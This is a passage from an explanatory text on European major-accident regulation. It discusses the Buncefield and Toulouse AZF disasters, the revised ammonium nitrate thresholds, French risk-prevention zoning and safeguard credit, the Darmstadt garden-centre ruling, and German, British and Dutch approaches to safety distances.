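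The board noted that development around Buncefield had grown gradually, and suggested that planners pay more attention to the total population at risk. It also asked HSE to consider giving more weight to the likelihood of an accident, taking all the safeguards into account. This would require good evidence that the safeguards worked. HSE had traditionally assumed in its advice that operators fully complied with workplace safety law, but this was not true at Buncefield.

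### Buncefield and the case for counting safeguards

If tiers had depended on safeguards, HOSL could have cited a gauge with three alarms, a separate automatic shut-off and concrete bunds that supposedly met industry codes. An authority that accepted this evidence might have moved the site to a lower tier, even though the shut-off switch could stop working whenever its lever fell. Even the bunds, which were passive safeguards, failed at their joints.

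Buncefield is good evidence against lowering a site's tier because of what its operator writes about its equipment. It is weaker evidence against the exemption proposed in 2010, which would have applied only where a major accident was impossible. A tank with 6 million litres of petrol should not have qualified.

Buncefield also casts doubt on the Commission's claim that the petroleum industry's safety systems are highly standardised, which is one reason for the high petroleum thresholds. In 2007 the investigation board found that the sector had no common, systematic way to decide how reliable its protective systems should be. The 2009 standards have made the Commission's claim more accurate for Britain than it would have been in 2005. The petrol that escaped weighed roughly 190 tonnes, less than a tenth of today's lower-tier threshold.

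The accident is also awkward for defenders of the present system, since neither upper-tier status nor a safety report prevented it. They can reply that the law allowed the authorities to punish the companies and improve other depots. A court dealt with five companies in 2010, and the COMAH Competent Authority lists these fines:

| Company | Major-accident regulations | Workplace safety law | Water pollution law |
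|---|---|---|---|
| HOSL | £1,000,000 | – | £450,000 |
| Total UK | – | £2,000,000 | £600,000 |
| BPA | £150,000 | – | £150,000 |
| Motherwell | – | £1,000 | – |
| TAV Engineering | – | £1,000 | – |

The fines and £4.1 million in costs add up to about £8.4 million, but HSE's figure is almost £10 million. Much of the difference may come from Total's fine for the workplace offences, which SHP reports as £3 million.

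The table only partly supports the defenders' reply. About a quarter of the fines were for breaches of the major-accident regulations, and the rest were under laws that also apply to ordinary businesses. HOSL and BPA broke the general duty that covers both tiers, so the prosecutions did not depend on upper-tier status.

The regulations applied to any site with enough fuel, so the authority already knew which 108 depots to visit and could order improvements there without waiting for another accident. It served three improvement notices as a result of the visits.

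## Toulouse 2001, new thresholds and French zoning around plants

On 21 September 2001, four years before Buncefield, a store of rejected ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF fertiliser plant in Toulouse, an upper-tier site, and killed 31 people. As at Buncefield, nobody had planned for such an accident. The plant's hazard studies, the French form of safety report, were up to date but had dismissed an explosion of this kind. The EU responded by setting a very low threshold for rejected ammonium nitrate. France rewrote its rules for the land around dangerous sites and set exact conditions under which a safeguard can reduce the area those rules cover.

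### The explosion in shed 221

The AZF factory stood about 3 km from the city centre and belonged to Grande Paroisse, part of the TotalFinaElf group. It made ammonium nitrate for fertilisers and quarry explosives. Shed 221 held batches with the wrong grain size or composition, which the company sent to other factories for reuse. According to the Ministry for Regional Development and the Environment's *Explosion at the AZF factory in Toulouse* (2001), the shed had permission to hold 500 tonnes and contained between 300 and 400 on the day of the explosion. Subcontractors ran the shed, which had no fire detection system and lacked the nitrogen oxide detectors fitted in larger stores on the site.

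The shed exploded at 10:17 with the force of 20 to 40 tonnes of TNT and left a crater 7 metres deep. BARPI's *Explosion in the AZF fertilizer plant* (2013), a case study from the French government's accident-analysis bureau, counts 21 deaths at the plant, one at the neighbouring chemical company SNPE and nine elsewhere. The journal *Loss Prevention Bulletin* gives 30 deaths and up to 10,000 injured. The blast damaged 25,550 homes, 11,180 of them seriously, and insurers estimated the damage at €1.5 billion to €2.3 billion. Doctors tested nearly 6,000 pupils from schools within 2 km and found hearing loss in about 6%.

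In 2006, the court's experts blamed a chemical accident. They believed that a few dozen kilograms of a swimming-pool chlorine compound had become mixed with 500 kg of ammonium nitrate, and that somebody tipped the mixture onto the main pile about 20 minutes before the explosion. BARPI notes that none of the proposed explanations was generally accepted.

The disaster could have been far worse, because the complex also held large stocks of ammonia, chlorine and phosgene, a poisonous gas used to make other chemicals. At AZF, a building happened to stand between the explosion and the pressurised ammonia tanks 300 metres away, and it took the blast. At SNPE, across a branch of the river, none of the technical installations leaked, and the ministry's investigators credited the plant's design. The company had divided its phosgene among small, confined underground tanks, built protective walls and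 installed more safety devices than it strictly needed.

### What the hazard studies had left out

AZF's operator had studied dozens of accident scenarios. Its study of ammonium nitrate, written in 1990 and supplemented in 1995, dealt with a building other than shed 221, which could hold 15,000 tonnes of bulk fertiliser. The operator concluded that only a fairly powerful detonator could make the material explode, and so left detonation out. The external emergency plan did not cover such an explosion either. The investigators' list of studies includes none for shed 221.

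Inspectors and outside experts had accepted this reasoning. The inspectors visited the site about twice a year, most recently in May 2001, but concentrated on chlorine and ammonia. The investigators considered this normal given the resources available, and proposed doubling the number of inspectors.

The operator's conclusion was reasonable for fertiliser that met its specification. In the worst known precedent, at Oppau in Germany in 1921, workers were using explosive charges to break up a hardened pile when it blew up and killed 561 people. But the Oppau factory had also changed the composition of its mixture shortly before. The risk of detonation varies greatly with the properties of the product and any contamination. Shed 221 was for defective batches, so a study of good fertiliser in another building was of little use in assessing the risk there.

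The planning rules had the same gap. In 1989 the authorities drew a protection zone around the chemical complex, based on ten-minute toxic leaks from pipes. They did not consider an ammonium nitrate explosion or a leak from a parked tanker. Yet AZF's worst scenario was the sudden rupture of a chlorine tanker, with lethal effects beyond 2,500 metres and irreversible harm beyond 5,000 metres, far enough to reach the city centre.

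The authorities also measured danger inconsistently. They set the limit of the chlorine zone at the concentration that begins to cause irreversible harm, but the limit of the phosgene zone at the concentration that would kill half the people exposed. Using the chlorine criterion would have moved the phosgene limit from 900 metres to more than 2,000. Some of the companies' hazard studies had also used the 50% death rate, and the Ministry for Regional Development and the Environment suspected that the companies chose it to avoid distances that planners could not have applied.

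The rules did little about existing buildings in the zone. The Bikini, a nightclub less than 200 metres from SNPE, had permission for 300 people. To obtain an extension in 1992, the club's architect certified that its capacity would rise only from 500 to 502. When the owner applied for a licence to admit more people, the architect recalculated and found that the same project would reduce the capacity from 400 to 369. The authorities approved the extension, and by 2001 the club probably admitted more than 500 people.

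### How three accidents changed the thresholds

The EU was already preparing to amend Seveso II because of two accidents in 2000. In January, a cyanide spill at Baia Mare in Romania polluted the Danube. In May, fireworks exploded at Enschede in the Netherlands. The European Commission pointed out that AZF, unlike these two sites, had been fully covered by the Directive. A wider scope or lower thresholds could therefore bring sites like those two under the Directive, but AZF was already in the upper tier. It held up to 6,315 tonnes of ammonia, more than 30 times today's upper-tier threshold for that substance.

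The amendment, *Directive 2003/105/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003), responded to all three accidents. After Baia Mare, it extended the rules to the chemical and thermal processing of minerals, and to ponds and dams in use for mining waste, where dangerous substances are involved. After Enschede, it defined explosives more clearly, included fireworks by name and gave priority to the classification used for road transport. It also lowered the thresholds for substances that harm the environment and added more carcinogens. Member states had until 1 July 2005 to apply it.

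According to the 2001 investigation, lawmakers had assumed that the main dangers of ammonium nitrate were fire and toxic fumes. The 1982 directive set a single threshold of 5,000 tonnes for it. Seveso II had two entries, one for fertilisers and one for other ammonium nitrate. The 2003 amendment increased the number of entries to four, and all four remain in Annex I today.

| Entry today | Lower / upper tier | Before 2003 | Main materials covered |
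|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilisers capable of self-sustaining decomposition | 5,000 / 10,000 t | No separate entry | Compound fertilisers with up to 70% ammonium nitrate |
| Fertiliser grade | 1,250 / 5,000 t | Same figures | Stronger fertilisers that meet the EU's safety requirements |
| Technical grade | 350 / 2,500 t | Same figures | Purer material with very little combustible matter; solutions above 80% |
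| Off-specification material | 10 / 50 t | No separate entry | Rejected or returned material; fertilisers that fail the safety requirements |

The simplest of several tests that separate the entries is nitrogen content, which shows how much ammonium nitrate a product contains. Pure ammonium nitrate is 35% nitrogen, so a fertiliser with 24.5% nitrogen from ammonium nitrate is 70% ammonium nitrate. Above 70%, a fertiliser normally moves from the most lenient entry to fertiliser grade. The limit rises to 80% if the rest is limestone or a similar mineral, and falls to 45% if the product is mixed with ammonium sulphate, as the Oppau fertiliser was.

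A compound fertiliser belongs in the most lenient entry only if it can keep decomposing by itself. The United Nations trough test determines this by heating one end of a sample and checking whether the reaction spreads after the heat is removed. Fertiliser-grade material must meet EU requirements, including resistance to detonation. Technical-grade material may contain no more than 0.2% combustible matter, or 0.4% if it has between 24.5% and 28% nitrogen, because combustible impurities make an explosion more likely.

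Much of the off-specification entry applies without a laboratory test. If a manufacturer rejects a batch, or a user returns one because it no longer meets the specification, the lowest thresholds apply. A factory with 60 tonnes of sound fertiliser has only 5% of the lower-tier quantity, but if it rejects the whole batch, it moves into the upper tier. The 2003 amendment made an exception for end users, such as farmers, who temporarily keep spoiled fertiliser before sending it away.

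On these figures, the 300 to 400 tonnes in shed 221 would have been six to eight times the upper-tier quantity, compared with at most 16% of it under the old figures for "other" ammonium nitrate. The investigators had recommended treating such material as an explosive, and it now has the same thresholds as most explosives. The new entry makes a shed like this much harder to overlook at a smaller site, but at a plant the size of AZF the operator would still have to recognise the right accident scenario.

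### The French risk prevention plans

The French law of 30 July 2003 addressed both that problem and the problem of existing buildings. It required the state to draw up a technological risk prevention plan (PPRT) for the area around each of the most dangerous installations, most of which are upper-tier sites. The prefect, the government's representative in each department, prepares the plan with the operator, local authorities and a local information committee, and puts it to a public inquiry.

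A plan can restrict new building and require owners to reinforce existing buildings, for instance with stronger windows. It can also give local authorities first refusal on property for sale. Where the danger to life is serious enough, owners can gain the right to make the authorities buy their property, and the authorities can expropriate the most exposed homes. Agreements between the parties set out who pays, and the state contributes.

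The method begins with the hazard study. The Ministère de l'Ecologie et du Développement Durable's *Arrêté du 29/09/05 relatif à l'évaluation et à la prise en compte* (2005), an order from the environment ministry, requires the operator to place each possible accident in one of five probability classes. Class A covers events expected at least once in 100 years. Each further class is ten times less likely, so class E covers events expected less than once in 100,000 years. If unsure between two classes, the operator must choose the more likely one.

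The operator then calculates how far the effects would reach. The order sets these limits for harm to people:

| Danger to life | Toxic gas | Blast pressure | Continuous heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very serious | Concentration lethal to 5% | 200 mbar | 8 kW/m² |
| Serious | Concentration lethal to 1% | 140 mbar | 5 kW/m² |
| Significant | Irreversible effects begin | 50 mbar | 3 kW/m² |
| Indirect, from broken glass | – | 20 mbar | – |

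Severity, unlike intensity, depends on how many people outside the site would be exposed. To judge whether the plant itself is acceptable, officials place each possible accident on a grid of 25 boxes according to its severity and probability. If an accident falls in a box marked "non", the prefect should not authorise a new installation as proposed, and the operator of an existing one must reduce the risk by a set deadline. If it falls in an intermediate area, the operator must keep looking for affordable improvements.

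For the plan's map, officials use intensity and probability. The Ministère de l'Ecologie et du Développement Durable's *Circulaire du 03/10/05 relative à la mise en œuvre des plans* (2005), a set of instructions to prefects, describes five steps for accidents that develop too quickly for people to reach safety. Officials repeat them at each point on the map, separately for toxic gas, heat and blast:

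1. Find the highest intensity that any accident would cause there.
2. List all the accidents that would reach that intensity.
3. Add up their probabilities, counting ten class E accidents as one class D accident.
4. Place the total in one of three bands: above D, between five Es and D, or below five Es.
5. Combine the band with the intensity to give one of seven hazard levels, from "very strong plus" to "weak".

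Adding the probabilities prevents an operator from making a danger look small by splitting it into many unlikely scenarios. If six class E accidents could each cause very serious effects at the same house, the house gets a higher hazard level than it would with only one.

The 2005 intensity limits are less cautious than they look, because four people at Toulouse died outside the area that the limits would class as a serious danger to life. According to BARPI, the pressure fell to 140 mbar between 280 and 350 metres from the explosion. Two people died in a vehicle workshop 380 metres away, one in an electricity company's building at 450 metres, and a student at a college 500 metres away when a concrete structure collapsed. All four were in the "significant" area, where a plan would be more likely to require stronger buildings than to buy people out.

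### When a safeguard counts

Under Article 4 of the order, a safeguard can lower an accident's probability class only if it is effective, works quickly enough for that accident, and is tested and maintained. The Ministère de l'Écologie's *Circulaire du 10 mai 2010 récapitulant les règles méthodologiques* (2010), which replaced and consolidated the earlier instructions, explains how inspectors should apply these conditions.

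A safeguard should be independent of the process it protects and of the other safeguards. Inspectors should be especially careful if one employee is responsible for several safeguards, because panic, poor training or a misread screen could disable all of them. They must also check that the operator has not counted a safeguard twice. Accident statistics often come from plants that have the same safeguard, so the accident frequency the operator starts from may already include its benefit.

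Response time covers everything from detecting a fault to stopping the accident. If a guard checks a tank every two hours, the operator must add those two hours to the time needed for the check and the response. If staff have to put on breathing equipment before closing a valve, the time this takes also counts.

The ministry limits the credit for human action unless the operator can justify more. A response by staff after something has gone wrong can lower the probability by one class at most. A preventive check can lower it by two classes if somebody other than the process operator carries it out. When a sensor alerts an employee who then closes a remote valve, the credit for the whole chain is limited to that of its weakest part. Staff need regular training and realistic drills, particularly for tasks they may never have had to perform for real.

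The Buncefield switch could pass its test and still be inoperative, so meeting the testing condition does not guarantee that a safety measure will work. In 2010, the ministry cited the Buncefield accident as confirmation that vapour clouds were a real danger, and complained that French hazard studies generally described them poorly.

The operator must include an accident in the hazard study even if a safeguard against it meets every condition, and must analyse what happens both when the safeguard works and when it fails. Before the 2003 law, operators of liquefied natural gas terminals could leave out a massive, prolonged leak on the grounds that all their precautions were very unlikely to fail together. Now they must describe any failure that is physically possible, and the authorities must account for it in the external emergency plan.

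The land-use map is more selective. Under the 2005 circular, officials leave out a class E accident if its low probability rests on safeguards in one of two ways:

- a passive safeguard protects against every identified route to the accident; or
- at least two technical safeguards protect against every route, and the accident stays in class E if any one safeguard, technical or organisational, fails.

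If neither condition suits the case, the prefect can propose other criteria after consulting the ministry. The 2010 circular also allows a fixed tank of liquefied petroleum gas to be excluded from both the hazard study and the map as a source of fire-induced explosions if its design withstands every fire described in the study. Road and rail tankers had no such exemption because operators had not proposed any protection in recent years that satisfied the ministry.

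In theory, a detonation like the one at Toulouse should now be in the hazard study because it is physically possible. Under the general rule, it should also stay on the map, even in class E, unless the operator can show suitable safeguards. AZF had argued from the chemistry of ammonium nitrate, and shed 221 did not even have a fire detector.

### Putting the chlorine hose through the filter

In the illustrative chlorine depot, the hose with its original valve and an independent alarm causes a serious release once in 10,000 years. That frequency is the boundary between classes C and D, so under the rule the operator must use class C. The release stays on the map, and any home exposed to very serious effects is in the highest hazard level.

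The operator now has three ways to improve the depot. It could keep the valve and add another that fails 1 time in 1,000, with its own detector and power supply. It could install two independent valves that each fail 1 time in 1,000, and replace the hose often enough that it bursts once in 50 years instead of once in 10. Or it could keep the original equipment and put the unloading area inside a sealed building that would contain the whole release 99 times in 100. In each case, staff still respond to the alarm and still fail 1 time in 10.

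| Safeguards | Average time between serious releases | Class | If the best valve fails | On the map? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original valve | 10,000 years | C | – | Yes |
| Original valve and a better one | 10 million years | E | 10,000 years, class C | Yes |
| Two better valves, fewer hose failures | 500 million years | E | 500,000 years, class E | No |
| Original valve and a sealed building | 1 million years | E | Not needed | No |

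The sealed building removes the release from the map, but adding one better valve does not, even though the valve makes a serious release ten times rarer than the building does. The rule is stricter about equipment that has to activate, because much of the result may depend on one component. The very low risk in the second row depends on the better valve, and if that valve fails, the risk returns to its original level. The valve still helps the neighbours, since the most exposed homes move down to the third-highest hazard level.

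This is a sensible way to handle very small probabilities. The ministry warns in the 2005 order that its probability classes are unsuitable for describing very rare events at a small number of installations. An inspector cannot verify such low probabilities by observing a depot, but can ask what would happen if a particular valve stuck. The rule is weaker on passive safeguards, which do not have to pass the same test even though they can also fail, as the bunds at Buncefield did.

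Even with the large release removed, the map might still show a smaller one. When the valve works, some chlorine escapes before it closes, and with the original hose this happens about once in ten years. If this smaller cloud crosses the fence, officials must map it as a class A accident.

The French system therefore takes account of safeguards that are left out of the tier calculation. The depot stays in the upper tier, but a good enough building could save its neighbours from a ban on extensions or the loss of their homes, and save the operator and the state part of the cost. The ministry also wants safeguards to count when it judges the plant itself, and describes its 25-box grid as a lever for encouraging operators to reduce risk.

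The zoning may outlast the safeguard that justified it. If planners allow homes on land that the sealed building has freed, the homes will still be there when the doors no longer close properly. Before the explosion at Toulouse, residents and local politicians asked the authorities to shrink the 1989 zone because the plants had become safer, and the authorities refused. An operator can now get a smaller zone with the right evidence. *How to exclude a hazardous event from a PPRT?*, an article in the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, describes a procedure that begins with a list of accidents proposed by the operator. Officials check the exclusions closely, since the accidents that operators want to leave out are usually the major ones.

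### Carrying out the plans

The ministry tested the method in eight experimental plans and meant to launch the rest in four waves from 2006, according to a question put to a minister in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. As soon as the prefect ordered a plan, and before it was finished, anybody selling or letting property in the study area had to tell buyers or tenants about the risk. The ministry therefore asked prefects to draw these areas as tightly as possible.

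A plan protects people only if its measures are carried out, such as strengthening windows, buying houses or moving a tank. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, found in a report on industrial risks that prescribed measures had not been carried out sufficiently. It also noted that France had decided in 2003 not to create such plans for infrastructure. A marshalling yard full of chlorine wagons can therefore lack the protection required around a depot with the same stock. After Toulouse, the French government had nevertheless asked its European partners to re-examine the risk of major accidents at places including ports and marshalling yards.

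The maps are still changing. An order of September 2025 amended the 2005 rules, and in May 2026 the ministry's risk-prevention directorate (Direction générale de la prévention des risques) began work on a common digital format for the maps in hazard studies, as its slides *GT Cartographies des études de dangers* (2026) show.

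## The Darmstadt garden centre and safety distances

France has detailed national rules for mapping the danger around a plant, but the Directive prescribes no method. Article 13 requires member states to maintain "appropriate safety distances" between dangerous sites and the public in the long term, but does not specify the distances. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in a dispute over a garden centre in the German city of Darmstadt on who must consider these distances, and whether an authority may approve a building that is too close.

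### A shop near a chemical plant

The facts come from the court's judgment, *Land Hessen v Franz Mücksch OHG* (2011). The firm Franz Mücksch owned land on an industrial estate in the north-west of Darmstadt, where a scrap-metal recycler was operating. The firm wanted to replace the recycler with a garden centre. Large shops, wholesalers, workshops and a hotel already stood nearby. About 250 metres away, the chemical company Merck ran installations that used chlorine and other substances.

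No land-use plan covered the area. In such cases, paragraph 34 of the German Building Code entitles the owner to a permit if the project suits its surroundings, has access to utilities and meets the requirements for healthy living and working conditions. The city believed it was legally bound to approve the project, so it gave preliminary permission without considering the distance to Merck.

Merck objected to the garden centre. A new neighbour can raise an operator's costs, because the authorities may require more safeguards when an accident could affect more people. Experts working for the city had mapped how far the potential hazards from Merck's installations extended, and the whole plot lay within that area.

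Two courts nevertheless sided with Mücksch. Germany's Federal Administrative Court, the BVerwG (2012), summarised the appeal court's reasoning in a parallel case brought by the buyer of the land. DIY stores with outdoor sales areas already stood only slightly further from the plant, so one more shop would probably not lead to stricter requirements for Merck. The state of Hesse and Merck appealed to the BVerwG, which put three questions to the CJEU:

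- Does the duty to consider distances bind only the planners who weigh competing interests, or also an authority that has no discretion over a permit?
- If it binds the permit authority too, must that authority refuse a public building that is too close, even when similar buildings are already about as close?
- If it need not refuse, may national law oblige it to approve the building?

### What Article 13 requires

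The court based its answer on Article 12 of Seveso II, which Article 13 of the current Directive largely repeats. Member states must control the siting of new establishments, modifications to existing ones, and new developments nearby that could cause a major accident or make one more likely or more harmful. Such developments include roads, housing and places the public uses.

Planning policies and the procedures for carrying them out must also take account of three long-term needs. The first is to keep establishments at appropriate distances from homes, recreational areas, and buildings and areas of public use, and "as far as possible" from major transport routes. The second is to protect sensitive natural areas. The third applies to existing establishments, where the operator may have to take additional technical measures so that the risk to people does not increase. Article 13 therefore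 lets technical measures make up for some missing distance, although they never offset the quantity of dangerous substances in the tier calculation.

The European Commission said in its 2016 answers that buildings of public use include supermarkets, stadiums, schools and hospitals. An office with only occasional visitors does not count, because the person they are visiting can tell them what to do in an emergency. A road with fewer than 10,000 passenger vehicles a day need not count as a major route, while a motorway with more than 200,000 vehicles a day always does. The authority decides case by case between those figures.

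Article 13 applies to both tiers, but a lower-tier operator has to supply risk information for planning only when the competent authority asks for it. If somebody wants to build a school beside the chlorine depot while it still holds only 8 tonnes, the authority may have to request an analysis of the delivery hose that it would already have if the depot held 20 tonnes. In either case, the public must have an early opportunity to comment on the school.

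### The ruling on who decides and how freely

The court held that the duty to consider safety distances also binds an authority such as the city of Darmstadt, even when national law gives it no discretion. Otherwise a town could avoid the duty by never adopting a land-use plan. Member states may choose the stage at which the distance is considered, as long as this happens before the building goes up.

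Merck had argued that the authority must refuse any project of this kind. The court disagreed, because Article 13's predecessor required states to "take account of" the need for distances, not to refuse every project that falls short of them. The words "in the long term" did not support Merck's argument either. The court read them to mean that authorities should keep a sufficient distance where one exists and work towards one where it does not. Authorities cannot impose a newly established distance on existing buildings.

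The third answer conflicted with German law as the lower courts had applied it. A state may not oblige its authorities to approve a public building within the appropriate distance if nobody has properly assessed the hazards. The similar shops next door could be a reason to approve the garden centre but could not replace the assessment.

The CJEU also listed factors that the assessment may include:

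- the nature of the dangerous substances;
- the likelihood of a major accident and its consequences for health and the environment;
- the activity at the new building and how intensively the public would use it;
- how easily the emergency services could respond.

The court expressly allowed the likelihood of an accident to count in decisions about building near a site, although it plays no part in determining the site's tier. A safeguard that makes an accident less likely can therefore help to justify a building nearby. The court did not say how much weight the safeguard should get. Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, who advised the judges, had already found the Directive's wording somewhat vague, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *What does it mean, to "take account" of Strasbourg judgments?* (2011).

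### The German two-step test

In December 2012 the BVerwG turned the ruling into a two-step test. First the authority must determine the appropriate distance and whether the project lies within it. If it does, the authority must decide whether there are good enough reasons to accept the shortfall.

Only factors connected with accidents count in the first step. They include technical measures at the plant, if the authority can impose them on the operator, and measures at the new building, such as special construction requirements or limits on its use. Jobs and the local economy do not count, because the appropriate distances also help define the scope of the operator's safety duties, and the court did not read the Directive as making those duties depend on social or economic factors.

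In the second step, social, environmental and economic reasons can justify a building within the safety distance if existing development already breaches it. A project that would breach the distance for the first time is normally unlawful. If the arguments for a project concern the development of the whole district, or if other sites are possible, a simple permit is not enough and the municipality has to draw up a formal plan.

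The existing shops in Darmstadt mattered less than the lower courts had held. They made the second step possible, but the authority still had to consider the additional people the garden centre would expose, who could be considerable in number given its 9,368 square metres of sales space. Nobody had yet established the appropriate distance, so the BVerwG could not decide the case and sent it back.

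The judges also held that courts may fully review the distance an authority sets. The headnotes to Mücksch's own case, *Gartencenter in der Nachbarschaft eines Störfallbetriebs und Beurteilung auf unionsrechtskonformer Grundlage* (2012), describe it as a legal concept that experts can determine by technical means. This is hard to reconcile with the EU judgment, which gives authorities discretion to set the distances. The BVerwG read that discretion as applying only to the second step. Its reading gives neighbours and operators more protection from arbitrary decisions, but it also requires a precise answer where experts often disagree.

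### Standard distances and calculated ones

German experts mostly look for that answer in KAS-18, a November 2010 guideline from the Commission on Plant Safety, which advises the federal environment ministry. Planners who know little about a site can use the guideline's standard distance for each substance. If they have details of the equipment and surroundings, an expert can calculate a distance for that site. The guideline's predecessor, SFK/TAA's *Empfehlungen für Abstände zwischen Betriebsbereichen nach der Störfall-Verordnung und schutzbedürftigen Gebieten*, made the same distinction.

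The standard distances rise in four steps, from 200 to 1,500 metres. They are based on a ten-minute leak in average weather through a hole of 490 square millimetres, the cross-section of a pipe 25 millimetres wide. Each distance ends where the effects fall to a fixed limit. For toxic gas, the limit is a concentration that nearly everyone could breathe for up to an hour without serious or lasting harm. For fire it is 1.6 kilowatts per square metre, and for an explosion it is 0.1 bar. The fire limit is about half the lowest heat limit on the French maps, but the explosion limit is twice France's pressure threshold for a significant danger to life.

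At the chlorine depot, a leak of this kind could release about 12 kilograms of liquid a second, or roughly 7 tonnes in ten minutes, by a simple estimate for chlorine at 20°C. The tank contains enough to supply that leak for the full ten minutes whether it holds 8 tonnes or 20. The depot's standard distance is therefore the same in both tiers, and the operator cannot shorten it by moving to the lower tier.

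A calculation from site details replaces these assumptions with facts about the depot. *KAS 18* (Farsbotter, 2014), a presentation by an expert from the testing company TÜV Nord, lists inputs that include the real pipe size, the time needed to stop the leak, the local weather, and buildings or basins that would affect how the chlorine spreads. These details can shorten or lengthen the distance. A pipe 10 millimetres wide would release about a sixth as much chlorine as the standard one, while a pipe 50 millimetres wide would release four times as much.

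Measures that limit a release can shorten the calculated safety distance. Technical measures that prevent a release can do so too, but only if they are of high quality and separate from the part of the plant that has failed. A sealed building around the depot's unloading area is a good example of a measure that limits a release. An automatic valve could also help. If it stopped the chlorine after one minute, about 0.7 tonnes would escape instead of 7. But Farsbotter notes that stopping a leak at its source realistically rarely takes less than ten minutes, so the operator would need good evidence for the one-minute figure.

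Making the valve ten times as reliable would change little, because the method starts by assuming that a leak has happened.

For some sites, nobody has detailed information about the substances present. Farsbotter (2024) pointed out in *Angemessene Abstände Abfallläger* that permits for waste stores often give a total tonnage and a list of waste codes. The codes were originally meant for statistics and do not show whether the waste is toxic or flammable. An expert therefore has to make assumptions about the contents before calculating a safety distance.

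According to a talk in Saxony, *Die Leitfäden KAS 18 und KAS 32* (2015), authorities, experts and operators raised more and more new questions about applying KAS-18, and a working group formed in 2013 to deal with them. The speaker said that experts had been "sehr kreativ" (very creative) in some of their reports.

Since 2016, German law has allowed the federal government to replace this guidance with a uniform rule, known as TA Abstand. The Fachkommission Städtebau (2018), a body of planning officials from the German states, reported that a working group was drafting it and that it would not take effect before 2019. Two experts were still helping to prepare it several years later, as shown by the title of their report for the German Environment Agency, *Unterstützung der Erarbeitung einer Verwaltungsvorschrift zum angemessenen Sicherheitsabstand* (Ewen and Uth, 2021).

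The rule does not appear to have been adopted since. It is missing from the 50 completed, current and planned reforms in the Bundesumweltministerium's *Paket zur Stärkung eines modernen, digitalen und wirksamen Umweltschutzes* (2026), although the list is mainly about cutting bureaucracy and the environment ministry might have left the rule out for that reason. In the meantime the states have tried to make expert reports more consistent. Bavaria's environment ministry sent its authorities a joint guide to writing them, with a letter entitled *Vollzug der Störfall-Verordnung* (2018).

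### British zones and the Dutch risk limit

Britain and the Netherlands rely more on probability. HSE, which advises British councils on building near dangerous sites, usually draws three zones around a site that could release toxic gas, where a person would have at least 10, 1 and 0.3 chances in a million per year of receiving a "dangerous dose". Such a dose would cause severe distress to almost everyone and could kill especially vulnerable people. For some fire and explosion hazards, HSE bases the zones on consequences instead.

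HSE then considers who would use the new building. It advises against ordinary housing in the inner zone, against schools in the inner and middle zones, and against very large or especially sensitive developments in all three. It treats a shop with more than 5,000 square metres of floor space like a school, so it would have advised against the Darmstadt garden centre in the inner or middle zone. The council makes the final decision.

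Safeguards can shrink a British zone if HSE's calculation includes them. For instance, HSE uses lower failure rates for delivery hoses at sites with several protective systems than at basic sites. An operator gets no credit for obeying the law, because HSE already assumes compliance. The zones also depend on the quantity the site has consent to store, so an operator can often shrink them by giving up part of its consent.

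The Netherlands sets a legal limit on individual risk. A person who stayed in one spot continuously, without protection, must have no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed by an accident at the site. The limit is binding for homes, schools and other vulnerable buildings. For less vulnerable ones, such as small offices, an authority may depart from it if it has good reasons.

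The Environment Act, in force since 1 January 2024, kept this limit but changed how authorities deal with accidents that could kill many people at once. They now work with "attention areas" for fires, explosions and toxic clouds, where people indoors may not be safe without extra protection. The size of these areas depends mainly on how far the effects of an accident would reach. The municipality must consider the danger to groups inside them, and in the fire and explosion areas it can require new buildings to be stronger.

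Suppose that a serious chlorine release from the depot would kill a person at a certain house 1 time in 20, because the wind usually blows the cloud elsewhere. With the original valve and an independent alarm, the depot has such a release once in 10,000 years, so the risk at the house is 5 in a million per year, five times the Dutch limit. The valve that is ten times as reliable would reduce the risk to 0.5 in a million per year, which is within the limit.

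If the valve and the alarm share a detector, the true figure with the original valve is 27.5 in a million, and even a perfect valve would reduce it only to 25 in a million. To prevent optimistic figures, the Dutch authorities prescribe the software, the standard failure rates and the credit for common safeguards. An operator therefore can't get a lower figure by choosing a more generous consultant, but the figure will still be too low if nobody notices that two safeguards share a detector.

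| Method | A more reliable valve | A building that contains the leak |
|---|---|---|
| German standard distance | No effect | No effect |
| German calculation from site details | Little effect unless it also closes faster | Shorter distance |
| British zones for toxic gas | Smaller zones if HSE's calculation includes it | Smaller zones on the same condition |
| Dutch individual risk limit | Smaller area, within the official method | Smaller area, within the official method |
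| Dutch attention areas | Little or no effect | Smaller area |

### Consequences or risk?

A distance based on consequences is easier to defend because nobody has to prove that a valve fails 1 time in 1,000 instead of 1 time in 100. An inspector can measure a pipe, and two experts who assume the same hole size, release duration and weather should get similar results. If the distance does not depend on safeguards, it also remains valid when maintenance gets worse.

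A larger safety distance restricts the use of more land. A circle with a radius of 1,500 metres covers about 7 square kilometres, and one of 500 metres covers less than 0.8. In an old industrial city, the larger circle may contain thousands of homes and most of the possible sites for new ones. It may also keep people away from a place where the actual risk is very low.

Distances based on risk use land more efficiently and give operators a reason to improve their equipment. However, they are only as reliable as the failure rates used to calculate them, and teams of analysts have produced rates that differ by a factor of ten or more. For the house near the depot, a tenfold error would be enough to change the calculated risk from an acceptable 0.5 in a million to an unacceptable 5 in a million.

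A method based on consequences also depends on a judgement about probability, because somebody has to decide which accidents are too unlikely to consider. KAS-18 leaves out the sudden rupture of an entire tank. At Toulouse, the operator of the AZF plant had calculated lethal effects beyond 2,500 metres for the rupture of a chlorine tanker, much further than the longest German standard distance. The Commission on Plant Safety decided once, for the whole of Germany, which accidents to leave out.

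In 2006 the Commission's Joint Research Centre tried to bring the national methods closer together. Its *Land Use Planning Guidelines* (Christou, Struckl and Biermann, 2006) were meant to define a common database of accident scenarios and risk data. Shared data would make it easier to see whether two countries disagree about the facts or about how much danger to accept, but could not resolve a disagreement about how much danger to accept.

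For new homes on open land, it is better to start from the consequences of a possible accident. The homes may stand for a century, far longer than any valve will last, and keeping the distance costs relatively little while the land is still empty. In a district like the one in Darmstadt, where buildings already stand within the safety distance, a risk calculation is more useful because it can show which of several plots is the least dangerous and whether a sealed unloading area would protect more people than refusing one more shop.

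## Rouen 2019, inspections and sites below the thresholds

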